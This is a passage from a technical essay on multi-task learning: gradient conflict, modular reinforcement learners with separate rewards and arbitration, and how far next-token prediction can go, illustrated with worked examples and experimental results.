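Fine-tuning seems to produce more conflict. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) found that conflicts between languages are concentrated in a few layers of a language model, and proposed resolving them there instead of across the whole network. If this pattern is common, separating a few layers might provide most of the benefit of separate pathways. That would be consistent with the results of Mirebrahimi and colleagues, where late separation helped.

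*The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a persistent conflict between writing a report on a medical scan and meeting clinical constraints. Its main statistic is that 53.8% of the gradient comparisons were negative, but two unrelated gradients in a large network would also have a negative product about half the time. The size of the negative products is therefore better evidence of harm than their number.

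Simple changes to training can also reduce gradient conflict. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) trained a video model by switching at random between an image task and a video task, and the conflict between the two tasks' gradients shrank towards zero. Gradient surgery would have roughly doubled the computation needed for gradients, and according to the paper it was unnecessary in this setting.

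None of these measurements shows how much the conflict itself affects the finished model. To find out, researchers need to vary the conflict while keeping the rest of training the same. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) does this for models that both interpret and generate content, by removing an adjustable share of the generation gradient's component along the understanding gradient. If conflict causes the trade-off between the two abilities, removing more of the conflict should shrink the trade-off.

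### Conditions that favour separation

Separation should help most when tasks need different features and the network has too few units or connections to learn both sets. It can help more when data is scarce, because a separated network has fewer connections and so fewer parameters to fit. But if the tasks are related, scarce data can also favour sharing, since examples of one task then improve the features for the other. Engineers may therefore do best to share early layers and separate later ones, as in the grasping experiment.

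Changing demands are another reason to use separate pathways. If the system with one parameter trains on task A until $w$ reaches 1, then trains only on task B, $w$ moves to −1 and the loss for A rises from 0 to 4. Separate parameters would preserve what the system learned about A, but the input that identifies the task would also preserve it. With that input, training on A from $w = v = 0$ brings both parameters to 0.5. Training on B then moves $w$ to 0 and $v$ to 1, and the output for A remains correct.

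Large language models meet few of these conditions during pretraining. They have many parameters and a lot of data, and training mixes different kinds of text throughout. The text also usually indicates what kind of prediction is needed, much as $t$ does in the small example. This may help explain why *PiKE* found so little conflict. The case for separation is stronger when developers later train a model on a narrow task with less data, or attach a new part that starts with random parameters, as Driess and colleagues did in their robot models.

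## Giving each need its own reward

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty can usually deal with only one need at a time. Separate pathways might stop what it learns about water from overwriting what it knows about food, but it still has to choose one action. An artificial agent with several needs can handle this in two ways. It can combine the needs into a single reward and learn from that, which is called scalarisation. Or it can have a separate learner for each need, each with its own objective. Each learner estimates how good every action would be for its own need, and the agent combines these competing estimates only when it has to choose an action, in a step called arbitration.

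### Two needs and one drive

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs. They measured unmet need with a quantity called the drive:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^4}$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's current level of something it needs, such as water, and $h_i^*$ is the set point, the level it should have. The reward at each step is how much $D$ falls.

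Agents usually count a reward less the later it comes, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With rewards of this kind, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so an agent that maximises its rewards also minimises its future drive. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, credit this equivalence to Keramati and Gutkin, who used it to connect reinforcement learning with homeostasis, which is how a body keeps its internal state steady.

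Suppose an agent's two needs deviate from their set points by 3 and 1. The combined drive is $\sqrt{81 + 1}$, or about 9.055. If the agent reduces the first deviation to 2, the drive falls to $\sqrt{16 + 1}$, about 4.123. If it reduces the second deviation to 0 instead, the drive falls only to 9. With separate rewards, each need has its own drive, equal to the square of its deviation.

| | Combined reward | Separate reward |
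|---|---|---|
| First deviation falls from 3 to 2 | 4.93 | 5 |
| Second deviation falls from 1 to 0 | 0.055 | 1 |

Both designs favour the larger need, by about 89 to 1 with the combined reward and 5 to 1 with separate rewards. A single learner that finds water while it is very hungry therefore gets almost no sign that the water was useful. The same drink also earns more when the agent is less hungry, so the learner must learn the value of water at each level of hunger. A separate water learner gets a reward of 1 for that drink however hungry the agent is.

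This difference comes partly from the formula. If the combined drive were the plain sum of the squared deviations, the single learner would also earn 5 and 1. Dulberg and colleagues didn't test a single learner with that reward in 2022, so their two designs differed both in whether the learners were separate and in how much each need counted.

### Simulated agents with four needs

The agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around one corner of a square. When an agent moved, its internal level of each resource rose by the amount at its new location. All four levels also fell by 0.004 per step. They began at 0.5, below their set points of 5. An agent that stayed where one resource was plentiful would satisfy that need but let the other three levels fall.

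Both designs used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that output a Q-value for each action. A Q-value estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from taking that action now. The single learner was one large network, and the modular agent had four smaller ones, one for each need. The modular agent added the four Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest total. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total. Every network took as input the agent's four internal levels and the resources in the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. Each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

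Reinforcement learners usually need a period of random actions to discover what their actions do. Dulberg and colleagues started with fully random behaviour and reduced the share of random actions to 1% over a period that ranged from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods. The modular agent needed almost no added exploration, and with a one-step period it matched or beat the best single learners. The researchers suggest that the modules explore for one another, because the water module learns about the places the agent passes through while the food module leads it to food.

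In another test, the researchers clamped one internal level at 20 halfway through the run, which the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels stable, while the single learner's were far off target and didn't clearly recover.

The drive formula may explain much of this result. A level of 20 is 15 above the set point, and 15 to the fourth power is 50,625. If the clamped level remained in the combined drive, the single learner would earn only about 0.14 for reducing another need's deviation from 3 to 2, while the module for that need would earn 5. For reducing it from 1 to 0, the single learner would earn about 0.002. If the drive were a plain sum of squares, the clamped level would add 225 before and after each step, so it would not affect the reward. A single learner with that reward might have coped better, although its network would still have received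 an unfamiliar input.

Dulberg and colleagues extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2023). They report that modular agents were robust in changing environments and continued to regulate themselves well as the number of conflicting needs grew. Their analysis suggests two reasons: having several modules leads the agents to explore, and the agents' internal representations are more efficient.

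The grid world in the 2022 experiment left out much of what makes needs hard to balance. Resources stayed in place and never ran out, and all four needs had the same set point and fell at the same rate. Dulberg and colleagues predicted that the advantages would be larger in more complex environments, and they planned tests in three-dimensional ones. A combined drive sometimes works, too. Their single learner reliably reached a range of set points when nothing was clamped, and Laurencon and colleagues trained an agent on one combined drive to regulate two resources in a simulated body that could become tired and sleepy.

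### An agent that waits forever

Adding up the learners' values can also lead to behaviour that serves none of them. Suppose an agent has two learners, A and B. One action gives A a reward of 1, another gives B a reward of 1, and either one ends the task. The agent can also wait and then face the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9.

In standard Q-learning, a learner values an action by assuming that the best action for its own reward will come next. A and B therefore each value waiting at 0.9, the discounted value of getting their own reward one step later.

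| Action | A's value | B's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The agent waits, faces the same choice again, and so waits forever. Each learner's estimate would be correct if that learner controlled the next action, but they can't both control it. The true value of waiting once is at most 0.9, because only one of the two rewards can follow. Researchers call this mistake the illusion of control, a term that *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces to Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars.

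*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent choosing between rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ waits forever whenever $\gamma(r_A + r_B)$ is greater than either reward alone, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the rewards are equal, any $\gamma$ above 0.5 is enough. The paper compares the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical puzzle that dies because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would save the donkey because its options are equally good, but the agent would still wait because it estimates that waiting is better than acting.

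An agent can get stuck this way even if it has no action for waiting. In another of their examples, there is a wall to the south of the agent and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is, and the learners value this at $3\gamma^2$ in total. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so that move totals $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 2.43 for the wall and about 2.36 for a fruit, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

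Laroche and colleagues saw the same problem in a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions, each with its own learner, and two ghosts that moved at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost optimally, but a reward ten steps away was worth only about 0.0001 of an immediate one, compared with about 0.35 at 0.9. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the agent with the low discount factor could no longer detect distant fruit reliably.

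Dulberg and colleagues trained each module as a standard Q-network and added the modules' values together, so their agent was vulnerable to the same mistake. They used a discount factor of 0.5 for both designs because it worked best for the single learner. At 0.5, waiting in the two-learner example is worth exactly 1, the same as acting. The experiment therefore didn't test the modular agent at higher discount factors, which make getting stuck more likely.

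### Valuing what the agent will actually do

The repair is for each learner to value actions according to what the whole agent will do next. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a design in which each learner has its own reward and sends its Q-values to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. Each learner $i$ then moves its value for the last action, $Q_i(s, a)$, towards

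$$r_i + \gamma \, Q_i(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the new situation and $a'$ is the action that the arbitrator chooses there. This update rule is called Sarsa. Q-learning would use the learner's own favourite action instead of $a'$.

If the two-learner agent starts out waiting, it gets no reward and keeps waiting. With full updates, each learner's value for waiting shrinks by a tenth each time, so after six updates their sum has fallen from 1.8 to about 0.96, and the agent acts, for example by rewarding A. If it follows that policy from then on, A's value for waiting will be 0.9 and B's will be 0. The total stays below 1, so the agent has no reason to go back to waiting.

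The repair works because the learners are now all valuing the same future behaviour. Under any fixed policy $\pi$, their values add up to the value of the total reward:

$$\sum_i Q_i^{\pi}(s, a) = Q_{\text{total}}^{\pi}(s, a)$$

Russell and Zimdars found that learners using Sarsa reach the best policy for the agent as a whole, whereas learners using Q-learning don't. Although each Sarsa learner has its own objective, together they maximise the sum of the rewards. A perfect single learner trained on that sum would do equally well, so any advantage of using several learners has to come from learning faster or with fewer resources.

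One such advantage is that each learner may need to consider only part of the situation. A fruit learner, for example, can ignore the other fruit. But this can undermine the repair, because a learner that doesn't observe the ghosts can't predict what the arbitrator will do when one comes near. Laroche and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if every learner observes everything, but say this isn't guaranteed if the learners observe less. In their maze, learners with limited information still found a nearly optimal policy with a discount factor of 0.9.

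The arbitrator needs each learner's values for all the actions, not only its top-ranked action. Suppose learner A values three actions at 1, 0.9 and 0, and learner B values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. The second action is nearly the best for both, but an arbitrator that received only their top-ranked actions would never select it.

Adding the learners' values also requires them to use comparable units. If an engineer multiplies all of A's rewards by ten, the system will usually choose the action A rates highest. Engineers still have to decide how much each need should count, but separate rewards let them change the weights when the system chooses an action. Some tasks need strict priorities instead, such as avoiding collisions first and saving time second. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* explains that ordinary Q-decomposition can't handle these directly,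 and transforms the subtasks so that adding their values respects the priorities.

### Splitting up the score of a game

In the best-known success of separate rewards, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues split a game's reward into parts and learned a value for each (*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). They first tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent had to collect five fruits from ten possible locations. The network had ten output heads, one for each location, and a final layer that added them up. Ordinary training compared this sum with the total reward, while hybrid training compared each head's output with the reward from the fruit at its location.

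The hybrid version did clearly better even though the networks were identical. This adds to the evidence from Dulberg and colleagues, whose modular agent had separate networks as well as separate rewards and might have benefited from reduced interference. In the fruit task, the heads shared a hidden layer that learned from the sum of their errors, so splitting the reward can help without completely separate parameters.

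The method worked best when each head estimated how much reward would follow if the agent moved at random from then on. These estimates can guide actions because a location from which a random walker soon finds fruit is usually close to fruit. They are also all based on the same random behaviour, so they add up correctly and the agent doesn't wait forever.

van Seijen and colleagues then applied the method to the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. They gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward. The comparison below includes A3C, a method with a single reward, which received the positions of the objects as well. The score depends on whether the game begins normally or from a random point in a human player's game.

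| | Normal start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human baseline | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier published method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

The hybrid agent trained on about 150 million frames of the game, compared with 800 million for A3C. The researchers estimated that the full game has about $10^{77}$ possible situations, whereas each of the agent's nearly 1,800 value functions had to cover only about a thousand. These results were impressive in 2017, but the agent was tested against methods of that time, so we can't tell from them how the approach would compare with current agents.

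The agent also relied on a good deal of human knowledge. The researchers decided how to split the reward, removed irrelevant information from each value function, and specified how to calculate an object's value from its location. In the fruit task, removing irrelevant information improved the hybrid version but made the ordinary one worse. A hand-designed split may therefore be useful partly because it lets engineers build what they know into the agent.

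Arbitration caused trouble here too. An early version of the Ms. Pac-Man agent reached about 10,000 points before its scores began to fall. As the agent got better at estimating the danger from ghosts, that danger outweighed the value of the last few pellets, so it struggled to finish levels. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the combined value of the rewarding objects to between 0 and 1 and cutting the weight on the ghosts from −1,000 to −10. They had to balance the needs by hand, just as they would have with a single combined reward.

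### Separate values in human walking

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used separate rewards to model human behaviour. They analysed data from 25 volunteers who walked through a virtual room and were told to follow a path, collect targets, avoid obstacles, or do some combination of these. In the model, each kind of object has its own reward $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$, and an object at distance $d$ contributes $r\gamma^d$ to the value of an action.

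Different discount factors let distant objects matter more for some goals than for others. If a target has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, it contributes 0.51 at a distance of 3. An obstacle with a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.3 contributes only −0.027 at the same distance, so the walker would hardly react to the obstacle until it was close. A standard single learner would apply one discount factor to both.

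In the model, separate values also reduce the number of situations to consider, which might suit a brain with limited time. Suppose the path, the nearest target and the nearest obstacle can each be in 100 positions. A single learner would have to consider 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations, whereas three separate learners would consider 300 positions in total. Zhang and colleagues point out that the computation adds up across modules instead of multiplying.

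The researchers report that the model predicted people's paths with high accuracy, including in new arrangements of objects. This supports separate values as a description of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about learning because the researchers inferred the rewards from how people walked. The formula $r\gamma^d$ also assumes that the walker will go straight to each object, the same assumption that made the two-learner agent wait forever. The targets and obstacles in the room disappeared on contact, which encouraged people to keep moving.

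### Whether one number can express every goal

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that many problems involve conflicting objectives, that agents should be able to receive a separate reward for each, and that maximising a single number can be unsafe.

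Michael Bowling and colleagues made part of this dispute precise in 2023 by proving when a reward function can represent a set of preferences. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the five conditions, which are both necessary and sufficient:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two outcomes.
- Transitivity: if it prefers the first outcome to the second and the second to the third, it prefers the first to the third.
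- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two others doesn't change which of the two it prefers.
- Continuity: if one outcome lies between two others in preference, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two outcomes changes the difference in value between them only by a discount.

Having many needs doesn't by itself violate any of these conditions. The drive $D$ combines any number of needs into one quantity, and Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed drive function like this is compatible with a single reward. They add that a reward can depend on the situation, so it can also represent needs whose importance changes.

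They argue instead that some needs are limits, and that the agent has to stay within these limits rather than maximise anything. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of being caught at 5% or less. It has three options:

| | Food | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 8% |
| Hedge | 4 | 2% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |

The animal prefers the hedge to the field because the field is too risky. If each option instead comes with a 50% chance of staying in the burrow, the field gives an average of 5 food at 4% risk, and the hedge gives 2 food at 1% risk. Both risks are within the limit, so the animal now prefers the field. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can represent the animal's preferences.

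The best plan for this animal is to spend half its time in the field and half at the hedge, which gives 7 food at exactly 5% risk. An agent with a single reward would have no reason to prefer this plan if the designer represented the limit as a penalty, subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each percentage point of risk. With a penalty below 1, the agent would always choose the field, and with a penalty somewhat above 1, it would always choose the hedge. With a penalty of exactly 1, any division of time between the two would be equally good.

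This matters for AI only if designers want to limit averages. An engineer who runs a fleet of delivery robots and can accept a certain number of accidents per year would naturally limit the average risk. A single animal either gets caught or doesn't, and a scalar reward can represent that by giving the animal no reward after it dies.

Hamidi and Deacon's other objection is that completeness fails because some outcomes can't be ranked. Their example is evolution, which produces both grass and grasshoppers without making either better. This is reasonable as a point about evolution, but it doesn't show that the learning system inside one animal has incomparable goals. An animal that can't rank food and safety still has to do something when a predator stands near the food. Its choices might be inconsistent, though, and then no reward function would describe them.

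### What a single reward makes hard to learn

A scalar reward can represent a goal perfectly and still be hard to learn from. Hamidi and Deacon cite Dulberg and colleagues' results as support for keeping objectives separate, but those results concern learning. The single learner's scalar reward represented all four needs, but the learner had difficulty learning from it. Hamidi and Deacon also cite the varied dopamine signals in Lee and colleagues' model, although that model has a single objective.

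Laroche and colleagues separated the two questions in a small experiment. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to collect five fruits, and networks learned the value of each position from 1,000 examples with the correct values supplied. One network learned the exact value, which depends on the best order in which to visit the fruits, and five fruits have 120 possible orders. Another learned a simpler value, in which each fruit counts only according to its distance:

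$$V = \sum_i \gamma^{d_i}$$

An agent that knew the exact value perfectly would play much better than one that knew the simpler value perfectly. But with only 1,000 examples, the network learned the simpler value more easily. It learned faster still when it had a separate output for each fruit. When the discount factor was close to 1, however, the simpler value led to much worse play because the agent got stuck between fruits.

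van Seijen and colleagues make the same tradeoff deliberately. They look for a value that is easy to learn and leads to good behaviour, even if it doesn't lead to the best behaviour. This supports the third premise of the argument for AI in a limited form, since a single objective can require more data than separate ones for the same task. As data becomes plentiful, the exact value becomes easier to learn and the errors in the simpler one matter more.

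The researchers in these experiments also knew in advance that the agent needed four resources, or that each fruit would bring one reward, so they could give each learner a small, relevant part of the task. Engineers who want an agent to write software or run a laboratory would first have to decide what its separate needs are.

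## How far next-token prediction goes

Next-token prediction gives a whole language model one objective, so an engineer doesn't have to divide the model's task into separate objectives. The text determines what the model must learn to predict well. How much a model can learn this way depends on what perfect prediction would require, whether training can achieve it, and how much text that would take.

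### What perfect prediction would require

The case that one objective is enough starts from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor can reproduce it exactly. If the texts were all correct proofs, a perfect predictor would write correct proofs, even though it wrote them one token at a time.

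Next-token loss rewards a model for getting better at representing the process that produced the text. Suppose a text contains "17 × 23 =" and the next token is a three-digit number. A model that assigns equal probability to all 900 three-digit numbers has a loss of about 6.8 on that token, while a model that can multiply has a loss close to 0. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example. A weak model can guess that a patient with a cough will develop a fever because the two words often appear together. To keep getting better at predicting case notes, a network eventually has to represent how the disease develops.

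However, the reward for learning a regularity depends on how often it matters. If one token in ten million depends on multiplication, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by less than a millionth. Marblestone and colleagues made a similar point about the indigo bunting and the night sky. The chain rule therefore supports a claim about what a perfect predictor could do, but not about how much data a real one would need.

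### The objective and the computation it produces

A language model's training objective leaves open how the trained network arrives at its answers. People who call a model "just a next-token predictor" often assume otherwise. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed that assumption in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, by comparing models with humans. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. Alexander adds that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, yet someone carrying the one in a sum doesn't feel as though they are predicting anything.

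Alexander's main example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the network has to track how many characters are in the line. A separate feature for each position would take 100 features for a 100-character line, and a single feature that grew with the count would need finer precision than the network has. According to Alexander, Claude uses a compromise, representing the count as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space and rotating such curves to compare quantities. Nobody designed this mechanism or wrote it into the objective.

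Other specialised parts develop inside language models. Induction heads, a well-known example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which helps a model learn from examples in its prompt. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes neurons and patterns of activity that represent concepts longer than one token, such as people, and evidence that models plan beyond the next token. In language, as in the vision experiments, one loss can produce parts with different functions.

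Alexander's argument is a good reply to the claim that next-token predictors can't really be thinking. It is less useful for deciding whether next-token prediction is enough to match the brain, because it covers only how the brain learns by predicting sensory input. The dopamine recordings suggest that the striatum also learns from errors about rewards and actions. A network can also develop an elaborate internal mechanism that still solves the wrong problem.

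### Where training on correct prefixes fails

A common criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model may have learned a good plan and only failed to carry it out, so software that checks for errors and backtracks could help. They are more worried that training might not produce an accurate next-token predictor at all.

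To test this, they designed the path-star task. Several branches lead away from a start node and never meet. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the start node and a goal at the end of one branch, and has to write the path from start to goal. For example, if the connections are 8→2, 4→9, 4→8 and 9→1, the start is 4 and the goal is 2, the answer is 4, 8, 2. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one connection leads into each node.

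Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct preceding text at every step, regardless of what it would have written. When the model has to predict the 2, it already has "4, 8" as input, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts with 8 and can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A part like an induction head is enough for the lookup.

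The shortcut works at every step except the first, where the model has to choose between branches. To choose correctly, it has to chain several lookups backwards from the goal. Once it has learned the shortcut, it can learn this chain only from the first node of the answer, and a chain with even one wrong lookup is usually no better than a guess. If there are ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, there are 10,000 possible chains. If the model got feedback on each lookup separately, it would have to consider only 40 operations.

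Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs each, until the models fitted the training answers perfectly. They used transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and Mamba, a different architecture. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right branch about as often as random guessing would, 50% of the time with two branches and 20% with five. A transformer already trained on ordinary text did no better. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, even if the goal was on another branch.

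### Whether the objective is at fault

The right solution has a lower next-token loss. With five branches, guessing the first node gives a loss of about 1.61 on that token, and working backwards from the goal would reduce it to 0. The models could also learn the necessary lookups. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path in reverse, even models without pretraining solved the task with an ordinary next-token loss. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) therefore attributes the failure to optimisation, meaning that gradient descent on the next-token objective doesn't find the better solution.

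Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed teacher forcing. They replaced the correct prefix with uninformative tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

Later experiments showed that the explanation was incomplete. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) trained a model to predict only the first node. The shortcut doesn't help with that prediction, but the model still failed, so the shortcut can't be what directly prevents learning. At most, it removes the training signal that the rest of the path could have provided. The way the graph was written also mattered. When the question came before the graph and each branch's connections stayed together in order, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of branches from two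 to five.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) made the task learnable with teacher forcing and the next-token loss by hiding or replacing some of the answer tokens in the input. If the previous node is hidden, the model has to chain two or more lookups to predict the next one, which gives it intermediate tasks that lead up to the full search. Frydenlund calls the original claim about next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", but the method worked less well as graphs grew. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept standard teacher forcing and instead added subgoals to the training examples, which also allowed models to solve longer paths.

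The failure seems to come from combining a next-token loss with correct prefixes and a task in which nearly every step is trivial once the previous step is known. Changing any one of these can remove it. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also avoid the failure by writing the backward path first. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that such intermediate steps can make hard tasks learnable. They also conjecture that the failure would affect stories, in which a writer has to settle the backstory before introducing the conflict, but they didn't test this.

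### Predicting more than one token ahead

Another remedy is to add an objective to the same network. In multi-token prediction, the network has several output heads, and each predicts a token a different distance ahead. With $k$ heads, the loss at position $t$ is

$$L_t = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \log p_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Suppose the text is "the cat sat on". After "the cat", one head predicts "sat" and another predicts "on". If they give these tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, their losses are about 1.61 and 2.30, and the average is 1.96.

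Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared next-token and multi-token prediction on path-star graphs with two branches in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the number of training graphs. Training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million graphs. The model still received correct prefixes during training, and the trained model still generated one token at a time, using only its first prediction head.

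The researchers then removed the shortcut by using trees in which every node along the path branches. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training remained better in most settings. The benefit of multi-token training varied widely on other problems. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token training to 64.9% when the model learned to predict seven tokens. In 3-SAT, where it finds true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

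Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network of two layers. The head that looks two tokens ahead reads the output of the first layer, and the ordinary head reads the output of the second. The additional loss therefore trains the first layer directly and has no effect on the second. The first layer learns to find the goal, and the second learns to find the node that leads to it. Both layers follow the gradient of one combined loss, but they receive different teaching signals, which is enough for them to take on different functions without separate objectives.

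The additional loss also doesn't ask for anything that a perfect next-token predictor would lack. Such a predictor already determines the probability of the token after next:

$$p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\le t}) \; p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}, v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come in between. Multi-token prediction helps by changing which solution gradient descent finds, so it can be valuable even if the chain-rule argument is correct.

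*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction with four heads failed on graphs with five branches. The only model with perfect accuracy had learned to predict the order in which upcoming tokens would appear. However, Huang and colleagues saw backward search in a larger network on graphs with five branches, so the outcome may depend on details of the network and its training.

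*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) added a loss for predicting the network's own next internal state, and its models solved close to 100% of path-star graphs of every shape tested. It also found that several other multi-token objectives made next-token prediction worse, so engineers who add objectives to a shared network still have to deal with interference. Huang and colleagues note that large models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use multi-token prediction, so some developers evidently think the benefits are worth it.

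### Predicting in any direction

In his interview with Patel, Marblestone suggested a different limit. A language model is trained only to predict the next token from the earlier ones, whereas an area of cortex might learn to predict any subset of its inputs from any other subset. He calls this ability omnidirectional inference. In his example, "the quick brown fox ___ ___ the lazy dog", the words after the gap help to fill it. He said the idea was close to Yann LeCun's proposed alternative to language models.

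The chain rule implies that a perfect next-token predictor already determines the answer. If $a$ and $b$ are the missing tokens, then

$$p(a, b \mid \text{left}, \text{right}) = \frac{p(a, b, \text{right} \mid \text{left})}{\sum_{a', b'} p(a', b', \text{right} \mid \text{left})}$$

where "left" and "right" are the known words on each side. Every term on the right-hand side is a product of next-token probabilities. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum has 2.5 billion terms, and each further blank multiplies that number by 50,000. The knowledge is there, but extracting it this way is hopelessly slow. A language model can often fill in a blank if somebody asks it to, as Marblestone acknowledged, but it has to learn this skill from text in which people do such things.

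Patel asked why engineers couldn't get the same result by removing the mask that stops a language model from using later tokens, then training it to predict every token from every other. They could also train it to predict video from sound and sound from text. Marblestone answered that this "may be the way". Masked language models already do part of this, since they learn to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

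Marblestone's one reservation was that a network trained to fill a blank in the middle may not be able to fill one on the left. With 20 variables that can each be known or hidden, there are about a million possible patterns. Random masking covers many of them over a long training run, and the network may generalise to the rest. Marblestone imagines a system that could choose, each time it is used, which variables to fix and which to infer. It is unknown whether the brain works this way, and he didn't claim to know.

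Omnidirectional inference is an argument for an objective other than next-token prediction, but it doesn't require different objectives for different regions. A masked loss applied to a whole network is still a single objective. If every area of cortex applied the same kind of loss to its own inputs, the cortex would be close to the uniform predictor that Marblestone's 2016 hypothesis was meant to improve on. However, he expects the areas to predict different things, including the body's innate reactions.

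### Learning from a human amount of text

Marblestone claims more broadly that better objectives could help AI systems learn from less data. The BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, are a useful test of this because all entrants work under the same small word limits. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. Large language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), so the Strict limit is at least 10,000 times smaller.

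The most informative comparison comes from the BabyLM organisers' 2025 baselines. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) trained one architecture, GPT-BERT, on three mixtures of next-token and masked prediction. They tested each model in two modes, predicting masked tokens and writing from left to right. They also trained GPT-2, an older design, on next-token prediction alone. The scores below are averages over language tasks in the Strict track.

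| Model | Share of next-token training | Tested on masked tokens | Tested left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 93.75% | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-BERT | 50% | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| GPT-BERT | 6.25% | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-2 | 100% | – | 55.4 |

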